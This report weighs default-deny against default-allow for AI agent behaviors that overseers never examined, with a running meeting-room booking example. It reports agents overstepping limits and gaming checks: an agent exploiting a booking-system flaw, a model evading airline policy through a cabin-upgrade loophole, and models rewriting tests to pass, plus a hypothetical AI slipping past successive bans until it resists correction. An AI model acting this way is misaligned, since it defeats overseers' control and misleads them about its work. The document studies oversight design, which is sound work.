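# Default-deny versus default-allow for AI behaviors that oversight never examined

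## The question and where it comes from

Default-deny and default-allow are two rules for handling whatever nobody has approved or forbidden. Default-deny blocks or removes anything that lacks approval, or refers it to someone who can approve it. Default-allow lets anything go ahead unless someone has forbidden it. Security engineers have discussed them since the 1960s, mostly for files, programs and network traffic. The same choice now arises for AI models, especially agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The developers and organizations that oversee such a model can examine only a small part of what it could do, and the default determines what happens with the rest.

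Suppose a company gives an office agent access to its calendar and email and asks it to find a room for forty people on Thursday. Other teams have booked every large room. The company has approved searching for free rooms, booking them and writing to colleagues, and it has forbidden reading private calendar entries. The agent finds that the largest room is booked every Thursday for a meeting whose organizer left the company in the spring. It is technically able to delete the recurring booking and take the room. Nobody at the company thought of this option, so the company has neither approved nor forbidden it.

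Under default-allow, the agent deletes the series and books the room. Under default-deny, it reports that no room is free, or it asks the office manager about the orphaned booking. Nobody can tell from the two lists whether the old meeting still takes place. If it ended when its organizer left, stopping the agent is a false block, meaning that the controls stop a harmless action. If the payroll team still meets there, letting the agent proceed is a miss, meaning that the controls let a harmful action through.

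*An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (TechSpot, 2026) describes a real agent that went further. It found the class full and exploited a security flaw in the booking system to jump the queue. The incident counts as Australia's first reported case of an agent independently exploiting a live system during a routine task. Most people would have forbidden this if they had thought of it. The meeting room case is harder because sensible people could want either answer.

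### Approved, forbidden and unexamined behaviors

Every behavior open to an agent falls into one of three sets: approved behaviors (A), which overseers have examined and accepted; forbidden behaviors (F), which they have examined and ruled out; and unexamined behaviors (U). When overseers knowingly endorse a rule, such as "book any free room", the acts its writers had in mind count as examined, even if no one watches each one. Default-deny permits only A, while default-allow permits A and U, so they disagree only about U.

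U is by far the largest of the three. An agent with twenty tools and a ten-step task has 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, possible sequences of tool calls, even ignoring what it types into each tool. A reviewer judging one per second would need more than 300,000 years, and five more tools would multiply the count by nine. Most of these sequences achieve nothing. A weak model could not put together the rest, but a stronger model can, so the part of U that matters grows with capability.

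Testing still leaves some behaviors unexamined. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A behavior that appears once in a million queries has roughly one chance in a thousand of showing up in a test of 1,000 queries, but will appear about a thousand times over a billion queries. The paper's method estimates how likely each test query is to produce a given behavior, even if it fails to do so on the first try, and extrapolates from the riskiest queries to a much larger number. When the method was used to forecast misuse risk at 90,000 queries from only 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This extends what overseers can examine, but only for behaviors that someone has already named and can score.

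Training can also add to U unintentionally. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes cases where training a model to show one behavior also produced another that nobody had targeted. Further training could reduce the unwanted behavior to 0%, but the experimenters had to know about it beforehand.

Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, presents a more worrying version of the growth argument. It concerns an AI that picks whatever option scores highest on its goal. While the AI has few options, the highest-scoring one may also be good for people, but with more options the same goal can select something terrible. The entry's example is an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. At first it can do so only by performing its tasks well, but later it can administer heroin. On this account, U grows, and a strong optimizer will also tend to search the parts of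 U where the goal conflicts with what people want. The example is deliberately simplified, and the argument assumes a system that pursues one fixed score, which describes some AI systems better than others. Still, it gives a reason to treat good conduct over a narrow range of options as weak evidence about conduct over a wide one.

### Behavior, strategy and capability

In this report, a *behavior* is a kind of output or action that an observer can recognize by a stated rule, such as "deletes another person's calendar entry". *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines the word in nearly the same way, as a cluster of outputs under a scoring rule, and does not infer intent from behavior.

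A *strategy* is a sequence of behaviors that serves a goal. Overseers may have approved every step of a strategy without ever considering the whole. Anthropic found an example when it tested its model Claude Opus 4.5 as an airline's service agent. According to The Decoder, a distressed customer wanted to move a flight on a basic economy ticket, the airline's policy ruled out changes to such tickets, and the correct response on the benchmark was to refuse. The model noticed that any passenger could change cabin class and that tickets in the higher classes allowed flight changes, so it upgraded the customer and then changed the flight. Anthropic's report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, adds that the behavior disappeared once the policy stated that it was meant to prevent any path to modification. That fix came after somebody had seen the loophole. *A Theory of Least Autonomy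 in AI* (2026) argues more generally that each permission in a chain can look innocuous while the combination creates a risk that reviewing them one at a time would miss.

*Capability* means what a system can do, whether or not it ever does it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts the philosophers Harding and Sharadin's definition, under which a system has the capability to do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". A poor test result alone therefore proves little, because the system may have the capability without showing it.

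When a model shows no sign of a capability, the capability may be absent or suppressed. It is *absent* when the model lacks what the task requires and would have to learn it more or less from the beginning. It is *suppressed* when the model still has the ability but does not display it in ordinary use. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the difference in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small language model on English and Korean text and a second, called the oracle, on only the English text. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two models' outputs were nearly identical. Judged by behavior, neither model now knew Korean. But when both were given 500 training steps on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model recovered the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A third model, which started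 from random weights and had copied the same oracle, learned about as slowly as the oracle did. The pattern was the same with multiplication and division in place of Korean. These are tiny models with an unusually clean split between wanted and unwanted skills, but the results establish that models with matching outputs can retain different capabilities.

Researchers disagree about when knowledge counts as erased from a model rather than suppressed. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts it as erased once no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even if light retraining can restore some of it. Lee and colleagues would call the same model suppressed. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", is stricter than either. It requires the model to match one that never trained on the data, so the model must also lose any useful skill that came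 from it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) takes the most practical approach, which is to set the standard according to whom the removal has to stop. Suppression may be enough against people who can only send ordinary queries to a model, but it will not stop someone who has the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and can train them further. A developer who publishes a model's weights therefore needs the knowledge to be absent. One who keeps them private can sometimes rely on suppression, though clever prompts can defeat that too.

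### Where a default can act

Overseers can install either default at five places, from the making of the model to the moment before it acts.

| Place | Default-deny | Default-allow |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and weights | Keep only the abilities the use requires (passive scoping) | Remove the abilities on a list and keep the rest |
| Learned policy, the rule by which a model picks actions | Avoid, or ask about, whatever differs too much from trusted behavior | Pick whatever scores best |
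| Reward during training | Reward only steps that an overseer endorses | Reward good results, however the model reached them |
| Instructions | Read silence as "no" or "ask" | Read silence as "yes" |
| Check before each action | Run only what is on the allowlist, the list of approved actions | Run everything except what is on the blocklist, the list of forbidden ones |

A default holds more firmly in some places than in others. A model that has learned never to do something will refrain only with some probability, which depends on the input. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that a checker that rightly refuses 99% of the time leaves an attacker the other 1%. They prefer ordinary software outside the model, which applies the same rule every time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) stresses that this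 works only if the software validates every request. Even then, people can write too generous a policy or leave a bug in the software. An outside check can stop an agent from deleting a calendar series, but it can't stop the model from writing a dangerous answer unless it also covers text.

Overseers can choose different defaults in different places. A company could restrict a model with broad, barely examined abilities to a narrow allowlist of actions, and the combined system would be default-deny in its effects on the outside world.

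### Asking, and acting only where the act can be undone

In his mailing-list message *Hacking* (2005), Dinis Cruz complained that most security decisions were still binary, such as whether or not to allow this traffic or open this attachment. The complaint also applies to agents. In the calendar case, the obvious thing is to write to the office manager and wait. This is a form of default-deny, because nothing happens without approval. But it takes human attention, and approval prompts have their own problems.

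Asking for authorization works better when something outside the agent decides when it must ask. Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, observes that an agent can keep a legitimate goal while its workarounds go beyond the authority granted for the original task. Soto wants the surrounding system to require new authorization whenever the task changes materially, rather than leave the decision to an agent trying to finish the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends explicit gates for actions outside the current scope.

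The agent could also go ahead without asking, but only when someone can reverse the act. This is default-allow with a limit on the damage. Whether an act is reversible depends on what other people do in the meantime, and the agent may have little way of knowing that. For example, restoring a deleted calendar series takes one click, but by then the payroll team may have missed its meeting.

### Fail-safe defaults and Ranum's thirty programs

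The classic case for default-deny is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists eight principles for designing secure systems. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is that a system should grant access only when a permission allows it, not just because no rule forbids it. They argue that designers of any large system will give some objects too little thought. If a mechanism that grants permission contains an error, it tends to refuse someone, who complains, and the error is found. An error in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let someone in, and ordinary use may never reveal it. A companion principle, *least privilege*, holds that every program and user should have only the access the job requires, which limits the harm from any accident.

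Firewalls, which filter traffic between networks, made the principle routine practice. In *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy*, the US standards agency NIST advises organizations to block all traffic that their policy does not expressly permit, because hosts, networks and applications keep changing. A lecture slide from Imperial College London, *Default Authorisation*, recommends default-deny for networked environments but accepts default-allow in closed, trusted ones such as home computers.

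The best-known polemic against default-allow is *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, by the firewall designer Marcus Ranum. It ranks "Default Permit" first and "Enumerating Badness", the habit of listing everything harmful, second. Ranum recalls that early network managers switched off three risky services and let all other traffic in, so they had to keep blocking new attacks indefinitely. Ranum sees the same mistake in antivirus software. A typical package listed more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum's own computer held about 30 legitimate programs. Ranum saw no reason to maintain a list 2,500 times longer than the alternative, especially with hundreds of new threats arriving every month. When managers protested that nobody could know every program on a company network, Ranum asked how they could call themselves technology chiefs.

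### Where the analogy weakens

Ranum's retort depends on a diligent person being able to write a short list of good things. A firewall administrator can do this because internet traffic carries protocol numbers, and the administrator can permit the few that the organization needs. An analyst can also list good programs, because a program is fixed code that the analyst can inspect before adding it to the list.

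An analyst has no such inventory for a general-purpose model. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent in effect writes a new program for each task, so there is no fixed code to inspect, and nobody knows the right permissions until the user has stated the task. If a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in a project tracker, least privilege means access only to that issue and its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change. The system can wipe the agent's memory and start again, which is safe but loses useful context, or it can adjust the permissions while the agent's memory still holds text from untrusted sources.

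Engineers can list an agent's lowest-level operations, but an allowlist of them is almost no help in telling harmful actions from harmless ones. A browser agent does little besides click and type, and the same click can send a thank-you note or delete a year of records. Christodorescu and colleagues describe one system, ceLLMate, that instead checks the messages a browser sends to websites, where the meaning of an action is easier to determine. This helps in the browser, but it requires information from the people who run the sites.

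Saltzer and Schroeder's point about mistakes applies to AI better than Ranum's arithmetic does, but it needs a qualification. An agent can report a blocked request, but a model that has lost an ability in training may just give a worse answer, and the user may never learn that a better one was possible.

An allowlist for a general model therefore must consist largely of descriptions, such as "manage meeting-room bookings", rather than numbers like those in a firewall's list. Someone then has to decide whether deleting a departed colleague's meeting falls under that description.

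## When a new behavior counts as approved

No two actions are identical. If a company has reviewed and approved its agent's booking of a room for a Tuesday, booking the same room for a Wednesday is still a different action. An allowlist limited to the exact actions someone has reviewed would never permit anything again, so a usable one must also cover unexamined actions that resemble approved ones. The difficulty is deciding how similar they must be.

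A typical learning system looks for a simple rule that separates the examples people accepted from the ones they rejected. In Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes looking for a rule that is simple and also admits as little as possible.

### Four rules for seven numbers

Yudkowsky's illustration is a guessing game. One player has a set of numbers in mind, and confirms that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits these answers and is very simple. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" also fits and admits much less, and "prime numbers from 3 to 19" admits less still. The bare list of 3, 5, 13 and 19 admits least of all, but Yudkowsky does not count it as simple, and it can never admit a new number. The four rules differ over numbers that nobody has asked about:

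| Rule | 7 | 9 | 17 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Odd, from 3 to 19 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Prime, from 3 to 19 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | no | no | no | no |

A cautious system that does not know which rule the player meant can accept a number only if every rule it is considering allows it. If it considers all the candidate rules except the literal list, it accepts 7 and 17 but not 9 or 21. If it also considers the literal list, it accepts no number outside that list.

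Leaving out the literal list may not help, because a more ordinary rule can have the same effect. "Numbers ending in 3, 5 or 9" also fits all seven answers. The only primes from 3 to 19 with those endings are the four that the player has already confirmed, so a system that considers this rule alongside the primes again accepts nothing new. But a system that considers only "odd" will accept 9⁹⁹⁹.

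Which behaviors default-deny blocks therefore depends on the rules its designers consider. Two companies could both apply default-deny correctly, start from the same seven rulings and still disagree about whether 7 is approved, because only one of them thought of rules based on last digits.

Readers of the article asked whether a conservative concept is just a classifier that tries hard to avoid false positives, which here means misses. One comment gives a formula that penalizes a false positive a hundred times as heavily as a false negative and adds a penalty for complexity. That would not be enough in the number game, where all four rules classify the seven numbers correctly. None of them incurs an error penalty, so the formula selects on complexity alone and picks "odd", the least conservative of the four. Yudkowsky answered that training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed,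 so the system has to stay very close to the accepted examples.

### Burritos and how to make them

In the article's main example, an AI has to make a burrito that is safe to eat after seeing five burritos and five other things. None of the other things contains botulinum toxin, so the simplest rule that separates the two groups does not exclude poison. Its trainers could add a burrito laced with botulinum to the rejected examples, but the AI might then use ricin, and after a ricin example it might use radioactive iodine. A conservative concept relies on the accepted examples instead. Those five burritos happen to contain no poison, not even one the trainers have never heard of, so a rule that stays close enough to them excludes every poison.

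The danger grows when a system searches hard for the best option. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that if a goal depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer will often push the rest to extreme values. For example, suppose an AI has seen detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. If it uses the simplest rule for telling them apart, it may produce minuscule screwdrivers, which are cheap to make. The narrowest rule would stop it from making any, because it cannot copy any of the 10,000 exactly. Taylor and colleagues want something in between, but they are not sure whether "conservative concept" names one natural kind of thing or many arbitrary compromises.

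The boundary also has to be based on the objects themselves. Two burritos can look identical on camera when only one is poisonous, so Yudkowsky wants the rule to describe burritos rather than pictures of burritos. For an office agent, this would mean comparing behaviors by what they do to people's calendars, not by what appears on the screen.

*Conservative planning* applies the same idea to how an AI reaches its goal. A conservative planner makes a burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them, as people usually do, rather than by building nanomachines to assemble it. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI watches human players run around in a computer game and then controls a figure that has to move a box across a room. The figure can fly, but a conservative plan keeps it on the ground. In the meeting-room case, deleting someone's recurring meeting would stand out from the approved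 plans.

An unusual step is sometimes better, since the nanomachine might have fewer side effects than any ordinary method. Yudkowsky therefore also considers a planner that looks for the best plan and shows any unusual steps to a person before acting. This loses less usefulness than avoiding unusual steps altogether, but the person has to understand what the nanomachine would do.

Conservatism does not correct a bad goal. Yudkowsky concedes that a conservative planner told to produce smiles might still administer heroin, because the drug already exists. A powerful optimizer may also search for the strangest option that still counts as conservative. One possible fix is to treat an option as unusual if it is the only conservative one with the special property the optimizer was looking for. But any planned event is special in at least one way, because the AI planned it, and Yudkowsky leaves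 the problem open.

Stuart Armstrong's *concept extrapolation*, discussed in the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), is a more ambitious approach to new cases. The AI would extend its concepts sensibly when circumstances change, for instance by working out whether an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. This could recover some of the usefulness lost with a narrow boundary, but overseers would then depend on the AI's judgment in cases they had not examined.

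### Examples or a judge

In a comment on the burrito problem, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) distinguished two things that overseers might rely on. They might hope that the AI extends the concept "burrito" from its examples to new objects as they intended. Or they might have a procedure that can decide, given enough time, whether something is a burrito, and hope only that the AI doesn't make mistakes about the result. Christiano felt "hopeless" about relying on examples, but thought that with a working procedure, conservative concepts would need no special effort. An AI that can learn which things are *definitely* burritos can earn high rewards by making only those, so ordinary training already favors caution.

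Yudkowsky replied that both halves of this puzzled him. Generalizing cautiously from sample burritos seemed to him much simpler than defining an ideal test, which would have to cover every poison that people could detect with enough computing power. A real judging machine might also miss poisons its builders did not know about, or the AI might seize control of its reward channel.

Christiano answered that much depends on how powerful the judge has to be. An extremely powerful judge would be hard to build, but one only modestly more powerful than the burrito maker might be enough. Such a judge is practical because it doesn't have to examine every burrito. If it examines 1% of them, it can spend fifty times as much computation on each as the AI spent making it, and total computation rises by only half. Christiano thought a modestly more powerful judge would probably be enough, but was not certain,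 and still expected that simply asking the judge for a verdict would not work. Christiano considered finding a strategy that does work the biggest open problem for the approach.

The two researchers were in effect using different tests of approval. One approves a new burrito if it is close enough to earlier examples, while the other approves it if a judge would pass it, however odd it looks. A good judge would therefore permit more useful things. But spot checks during training don't catch a poisoned burrito among the 99% that nobody tests. When a mistake is irreversible, the judge has to examine every act beforehand, so checking 1% is no longer enough.

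### Learners that answer only when they know

Taylor and colleagues suggest defining a conservative concept as the set of cases that are unambiguously positive. A program can check whether a new case belongs to that set. The best-known framework for such checks is KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, introduced by Li, Littman and Walsh (2008). The learner starts with a set of candidate rules, one of which is true, and an adversary presents it with one case after another. For each case, the learner must either answer correctly or reply "don't know", and it then receives the right answer. It fails if it gives a single wrong answer. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes this as giving errors an infinite penalty and abstentions a finite one.

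If the set of possible rules is finite and the feedback is reliable, the learner can keep every rule that fits the feedback so far. It answers when those rules all agree on a new case and asks otherwise. Each question eliminates at least one rule, so four rules require at most three questions. Suppose the player in the number game means "odd numbers from 3 to 19". The learner asks about 7, and the "yes" eliminates the literal list. It asks about 9, and another "yes" eliminates the primes. It asks about 21, and the "no" eliminates "all odd numbers". Only one rule is left, so the learner doesn't need to ask again.

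KWIK learning is a form of default-deny that refers unclear cases to a person. It is stricter than default-deny has to be, because the learner fails if it wrongly blocks a request, just as it does if it wrongly allows one. Suppose a request is acceptable only if it meets several conditions, such as being internal and reversible, and the learner has to find out which of n possible conditions count. Li and colleagues note that a learner that may guess "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, all of them false blocks, in learning the rule. A KWIK learner may need a number of questions that grows like 2^(n/2). For forty conditions, that means at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million questions. The learner that guesses "no" must be told about each mistake, however, so it relies on complaints, as Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults does.

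El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, give a formal guarantee for *selective prediction*, in which a system may decline some cases. They proved that a system that answers only when all the remaining rules agree makes no errors, and that no other method with the same certainty can answer more often. They also worked out how often it answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new cases it answers is at least

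1 − (1/m) × [(ln 2) × min(|F|, |X|) + ln(1/δ)]

where m is the number of examples, |F| the number of candidate rules and |X| the number of possible cases. With four rules, 100 examples and 95% confidence, the system answers at least 94% of new cases. With 1,000 rules and at least as many possible cases, it takes 10,000 examples to guarantee 93%.

The guarantee of no errors assumes that one of the candidate rules is exactly right and that the examples contain no wrong answers. The guarantee about how often the system answers also assumes that the examples and the new cases are drawn independently from the same source. An agent that gains new abilities will break this last assumption and may have to ask far more often, but it still will not err as long as the first two assumptions hold.

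Both requirements are hard to meet. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) points out that the true rule for the real world will not be among the candidates, because hypotheses have to be small enough for a mind to hold. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) relaxes the requirement that the true rule be a candidate, but Taylor and colleagues note that the overseer may then have to supply exponentially more answers as the number of features grows. Adding candidates until one must be right creates another problem. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that with infinitely many rules, even ones as simple as straight lines dividing a plane, an unlucky distribution of cases can force the system to decline every case, no matter how many examples it has seen.

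Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, tested the idea on real language. Their system translated English questions about US geography into database queries and answered only when every translation scheme that fit its 600 training examples gave the same result. On 280 new questions, it made no errors and produced 59% of the complete queries, although real English violates the method's assumptions. The best conventional system reached about 91% precision and recall, though they caution that the figures are not quite comparable. By this rough comparison, requiring unanimity lost about a third of the answers, in a narrow domain with short questions.

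Large language models do not come with a list of candidate rules to compare, so developers have to train them to abstain or add an external check. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), a paper on tax questions, cites a test of 20 models on unanswerable questions, in which training for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average. It also cites work in which reinforcement learning taught models to abstain, but the skill transferred poorly to unfamiliar kinds of question. Its own remedy is a separate check that looks for contradictions in the question and overrides the answer. This raised abstention to between 70% and 83% and lowered accuracy on sound questions by at most 5.1 percentage points. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) instead repairs the model with ten steps of training on its own outputs. It finds that the model could still detect missing premises internally but had stopped acting on them.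 These results concern unanswerable questions, so they are indirect evidence about whether a model would notice that an action lacks approval.

### Three hard cases

Overseers often approve steps one at a time, and an agent then combines them in a new way. Khani and colleagues' system combines the meanings of words by addition and subtraction, so it can work out "area of Ohio" from "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa". This is sound if each word contributes the same meaning wherever it appears, but actions often affect one another. Li and colleagues imagine a bar with one troublemaker, whose presence starts a fight unless a particular peacemaker is also there. Suppose Dan has spent fifty quiet evenings at the bar, always with Rosa. If the owner considers only rules about single people, the owner can conclude that Dan doesn't start fights. If the owner also considers rules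 about pairs, Rosa may have been keeping the peace, so the owner can't tell what will happen when Dan comes without her. With 20 regulars, the owner could need more than a million questions to learn the outcome for each possible group separately, but at most 380 to test every pairing of troublemaker and peacemaker.

An allowlist of individual steps would have permitted the airline agent's cabin-upgrade workaround. Overseers can treat a new combination of steps as approved only if they have considered how the steps interact, or have good reason to think the steps do not interact.

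A familiar action can also become a different one when its scale changes. MIRI's talk mentions extremely small and extremely large sandwiches, which count as sandwiches but are no use for lunch. For an office agent, the equivalent might be sending a notice to 40,000 customers when the company has only approved sending one to 40 colleagues. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) offer a way to reason about such differences. Their agent can ask a mentor what to do, and they assume that the mentor's advice for one situation x′ remains nearly as good in a similar situation x. Following the advice for x′ in x lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × ‖x − x′‖, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations and L is a constant.

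The result depends on how one measures distance. Suppose distance is the number of extra recipients and L is 0.001. Going from 40 recipients to 50 then adds at most one percentage point of risk, while going to 40,000 gives a bound of about 40, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. If each tenfold increase instead counts as one unit of distance and L is 0.1, going to 50 again adds at most about one point, but going to 40,000 adds at most 30. Both measures fit a company's experience with small mailings, but they give very different bounds for the large one. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm works without being given the right measure, but a suitable one has to exist. They also proved that, without further assumptions, any agent whose questions become rare is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor could always avoid one. To rule this out,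 they assume that the mentor's policy comes from a learnable class, which again limits the rules under consideration.

The rule has to apply to the total number of messages rather than to each message separately, because an agent that sends 40,000 approved messages one at a time has done the same thing as an agent that sends them together.

Whether an action counts as new depends on how finely it is described. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable about an army neural network that seemed to distinguish Soviet from American tanks but had learned to measure brightness, because all the photographs of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all the American ones from a cloudy day. If a system's candidate rules mention only tank type, an American tank in sunshine isn't new. If they also mention brightness, the rules give conflicting classifications and the system flags the photograph for human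 review. But if they mention every detail, such as the exact position of each leaf, every photograph is new and the system flags them all.

Khani and colleagues faced a small version of this problem. "Largest" means "longest" for a river and "biggest" for a city, so rules about single words would have treated two meanings as one. They switched to pairs of words, which fixed the confusion but made more phrases count as unfamiliar. They could make the change because they knew the language and saw where the single-word rules failed.

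A system can sometimes ask which description of the approved behavior was meant. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* notes that a person shown the tank photographs might ask which category was meant, or produce new pictures that distinguish the possibilities. One answer can settle many later cases, but only for differences the system can represent. In the meeting-room case, deleting the old series is familiar if the description is "manage meeting-room bookings", but new if the description includes whose booking it is. If the company makes the agent compare owners as well as rooms and times, the deletion no longer matches anything approved, and the agent asks the office manager.

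## Why lists of forbidden behaviors run out

Default-allow depends on a list of forbidden behaviors. Ranum's objection to such lists was that outsiders keep inventing new threats. An AI that pursues a goal adds to this problem, because it may itself find behaviors the list leaves out. Suppose the company in the meeting-room example forbids its agent to delete other people's bookings. The agent still needs a room for forty, and the orphaned meeting still occupies the largest one. The agent could move that meeting to a storeroom, shorten it to five minutes or shift it to Sunday. Each of these would free the room without deleting the booking.

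### Three premises

Yudkowsky's name for this pattern is the title of Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, which predicts it for any AI that meets three conditions.

The argument that lists of forbidden behaviors run out assumes that the AI searches for whatever serves its goal. Suppose option X scores highest because it leads to the goal. If overseers block X, the AI keeps searching by the same criterion, and a similar option X′ probably leads to the goal too.

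The space of options also has to be rich, meaning that overseers cannot be sure they have described every relevant neighbor of X. For example, nobody who forbids heroin can check every other chemical for one that works almost like it. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because someone who forbids a program to play in the center can check the other eight squares and confirm that none is a close substitute.

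The last condition is that the overseers can't state exactly what they want. Chess has too many positions for anyone to list the good moves, but its rules define checkmate exactly, so a programmer can give a chess program the true goal and never needs to patch it. The entry contrasts this with a crude early program that, for some reason, keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board. If its programmer forbids that, it may start moving the queen to the left edge.

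When all three conditions hold, blocking one bad option tends to lead the AI to a similar bad option, because similar options share most of the features that made the blocked one score well. In an invented example, an AI that maximizes happiness gives 90 points to administering heroin, 85 to administering cocaine and 20 to telling jokes. A 100-point penalty on heroin lowers its score to −10, so the AI chooses cocaine rather than jokes.

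### Seven rounds with a happiness drug

The entry describes a series of patches to such an AI. In round i, the AI has preferences Uᵢ, and the best option it can find is Xᵢ, which the programmers dislike. They add a penalty Pᵢ, which is −100 for anything in a forbidden category and zero for everything else, so the new preferences are Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ. The AI behaves acceptably until it becomes more intelligent and can reach more options. It then chooses Xᵢ₊₁, which resembles Xᵢ but falls just outside the forbidden category.

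| Round | Best option the AI finds | What the programmers then penalize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Administer heroin | The AI administering heroin |
| 2 | Administer cocaine | The AI administering any drug on the current list of prohibited drugs |
| 3 | Invent a happiness drug that is not on the list | The AI forcibly administering any psychoactive drug |
| 4 | Build a separate machine to administer heroin | Any machine forcibly administering heroin |
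| 5 | Pay people to administer heroin | Anyone giving people happiness-producing drugs against their will |
| 6 | Advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily | AIs persuading people to use drugs |
| 7 | Alter people's brains to produce their own opiates | Nothing, because the programmers can no longer edit the AI against its will |

The programmers in this story generalize sensibly and catch every plan before the AI acts on it. Their patches still fail because none of them changes the part of the AI's preferences that rewards happiness. Broader bans also risk false blocks. In round 5, the programmers must word the penalty so that the AI does not try to shut down the better parts of psychiatric hospitals. After round 6, the AI goes back to helping landladies take out the garbage, so the last patch would appear to have solved the problem if the programmers tested the AI then.

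A person who had heard six such objections would understand what the programmers meant. Yudkowsky argues that the AI would not, because a word like "poisonous" seems simple to people but corresponds to an extremely complicated set of molecules. If the AI's criterion already contained a complete concept of "low value", the programmers could tell it to pursue happiness by any means except low-value ones and would need no further patches. Yudkowsky thinks human values are too complex for a few instructions or examples to convey.

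Today's language models have learned a lot from human writing about what people mean by "poison" or "against their will", so this premise is weaker for them than for an AI that started from nothing. But the concept also has to affect which option the model chooses, and a training reward that doesn't depend on the concept doesn't train the model to apply it.

Yudkowsky concludes that AIs should choose strategies from conservative categories that overseers have actively approved, rather than from all conceivable strategies except those on a list of exclusions.

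### Christiano's reply

In a comment on the entry, Christiano agreed with most of this but concluded only that the argument rules out particular designs, such as an AI that pursues an explicit and directly defined goal. Christiano thought that maximizing X while excluding some bad solutions with an improvised penalty "looks totally doomed", and so did not expect anyone to build such a system. People who want something they cannot define explicitly need a system that does not maximize an explicit definition. On this view, the argument counts against one way of building the AI, but not against default-allow in general.

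Yudkowsky found it hard to say where he and Christiano disagreed, and suggested it might be over whether advanced AIs will maximize *anything* over a rich space of options. Yudkowsky thought they would, and expected Christiano to offer approval agents, which choose actions based on what an overseer would approve of, as a counterexample. Yudkowsky bet that approval agents would also turn out to maximize something once somebody worked out their design in more detail.

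If that is right, making the goal implicit does not remove the problem. An AI that searches widely for the action with the highest predicted approval may find one that the overseer would approve by mistake, and if that action were blocked, it would find a similar one. An AI that compares a handful of ordinary options has far less opportunity to find such actions. The risk therefore depends on how hard the system searches, which is partly an empirical question.

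### Do present systems search around their rules?

Reinforcement learning makes a model's high-scoring outputs more likely, so training searches for whatever scores well. A model that scores well by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task is *reward hacking*. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared the sibling models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the same tasks and found that reinforcement learning was associated with substantially more hacking.

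Models trained to pass a test do not always learn to exploit it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another, and let them edit both. Of eight models trained to pass the test, only two learned to cheat, while the others got better at the puzzle. They then took models that had not cheated and, before reinforcement learning, trained them on about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. Two of these models went on to reach cheating rates of 80% to 90%, though Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated. Evidently, a small share of examples that contain a shortcut can make models much more likely to learn it.

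When one model cheated, it almost always rewrote the test to accept any answer, while another changed the target number to one it could reach. A ban on editing the test file would have stopped nearly all of the first model's cheating and none of the second's.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits a set of simple grid-world tests and traces the failures there to too little exploration. Capable models settled on a strategy that earned high reward early on, and they never discovered the safe one. The paper still concludes that hacking is a structural consequence of using capable models to optimize proxy objectives, the measurable stand-ins for what people want. That conclusion favors Yudkowsky's side of the exchange, since nearly every training reward is a proxy, whether or not anyone wrote the goal down.

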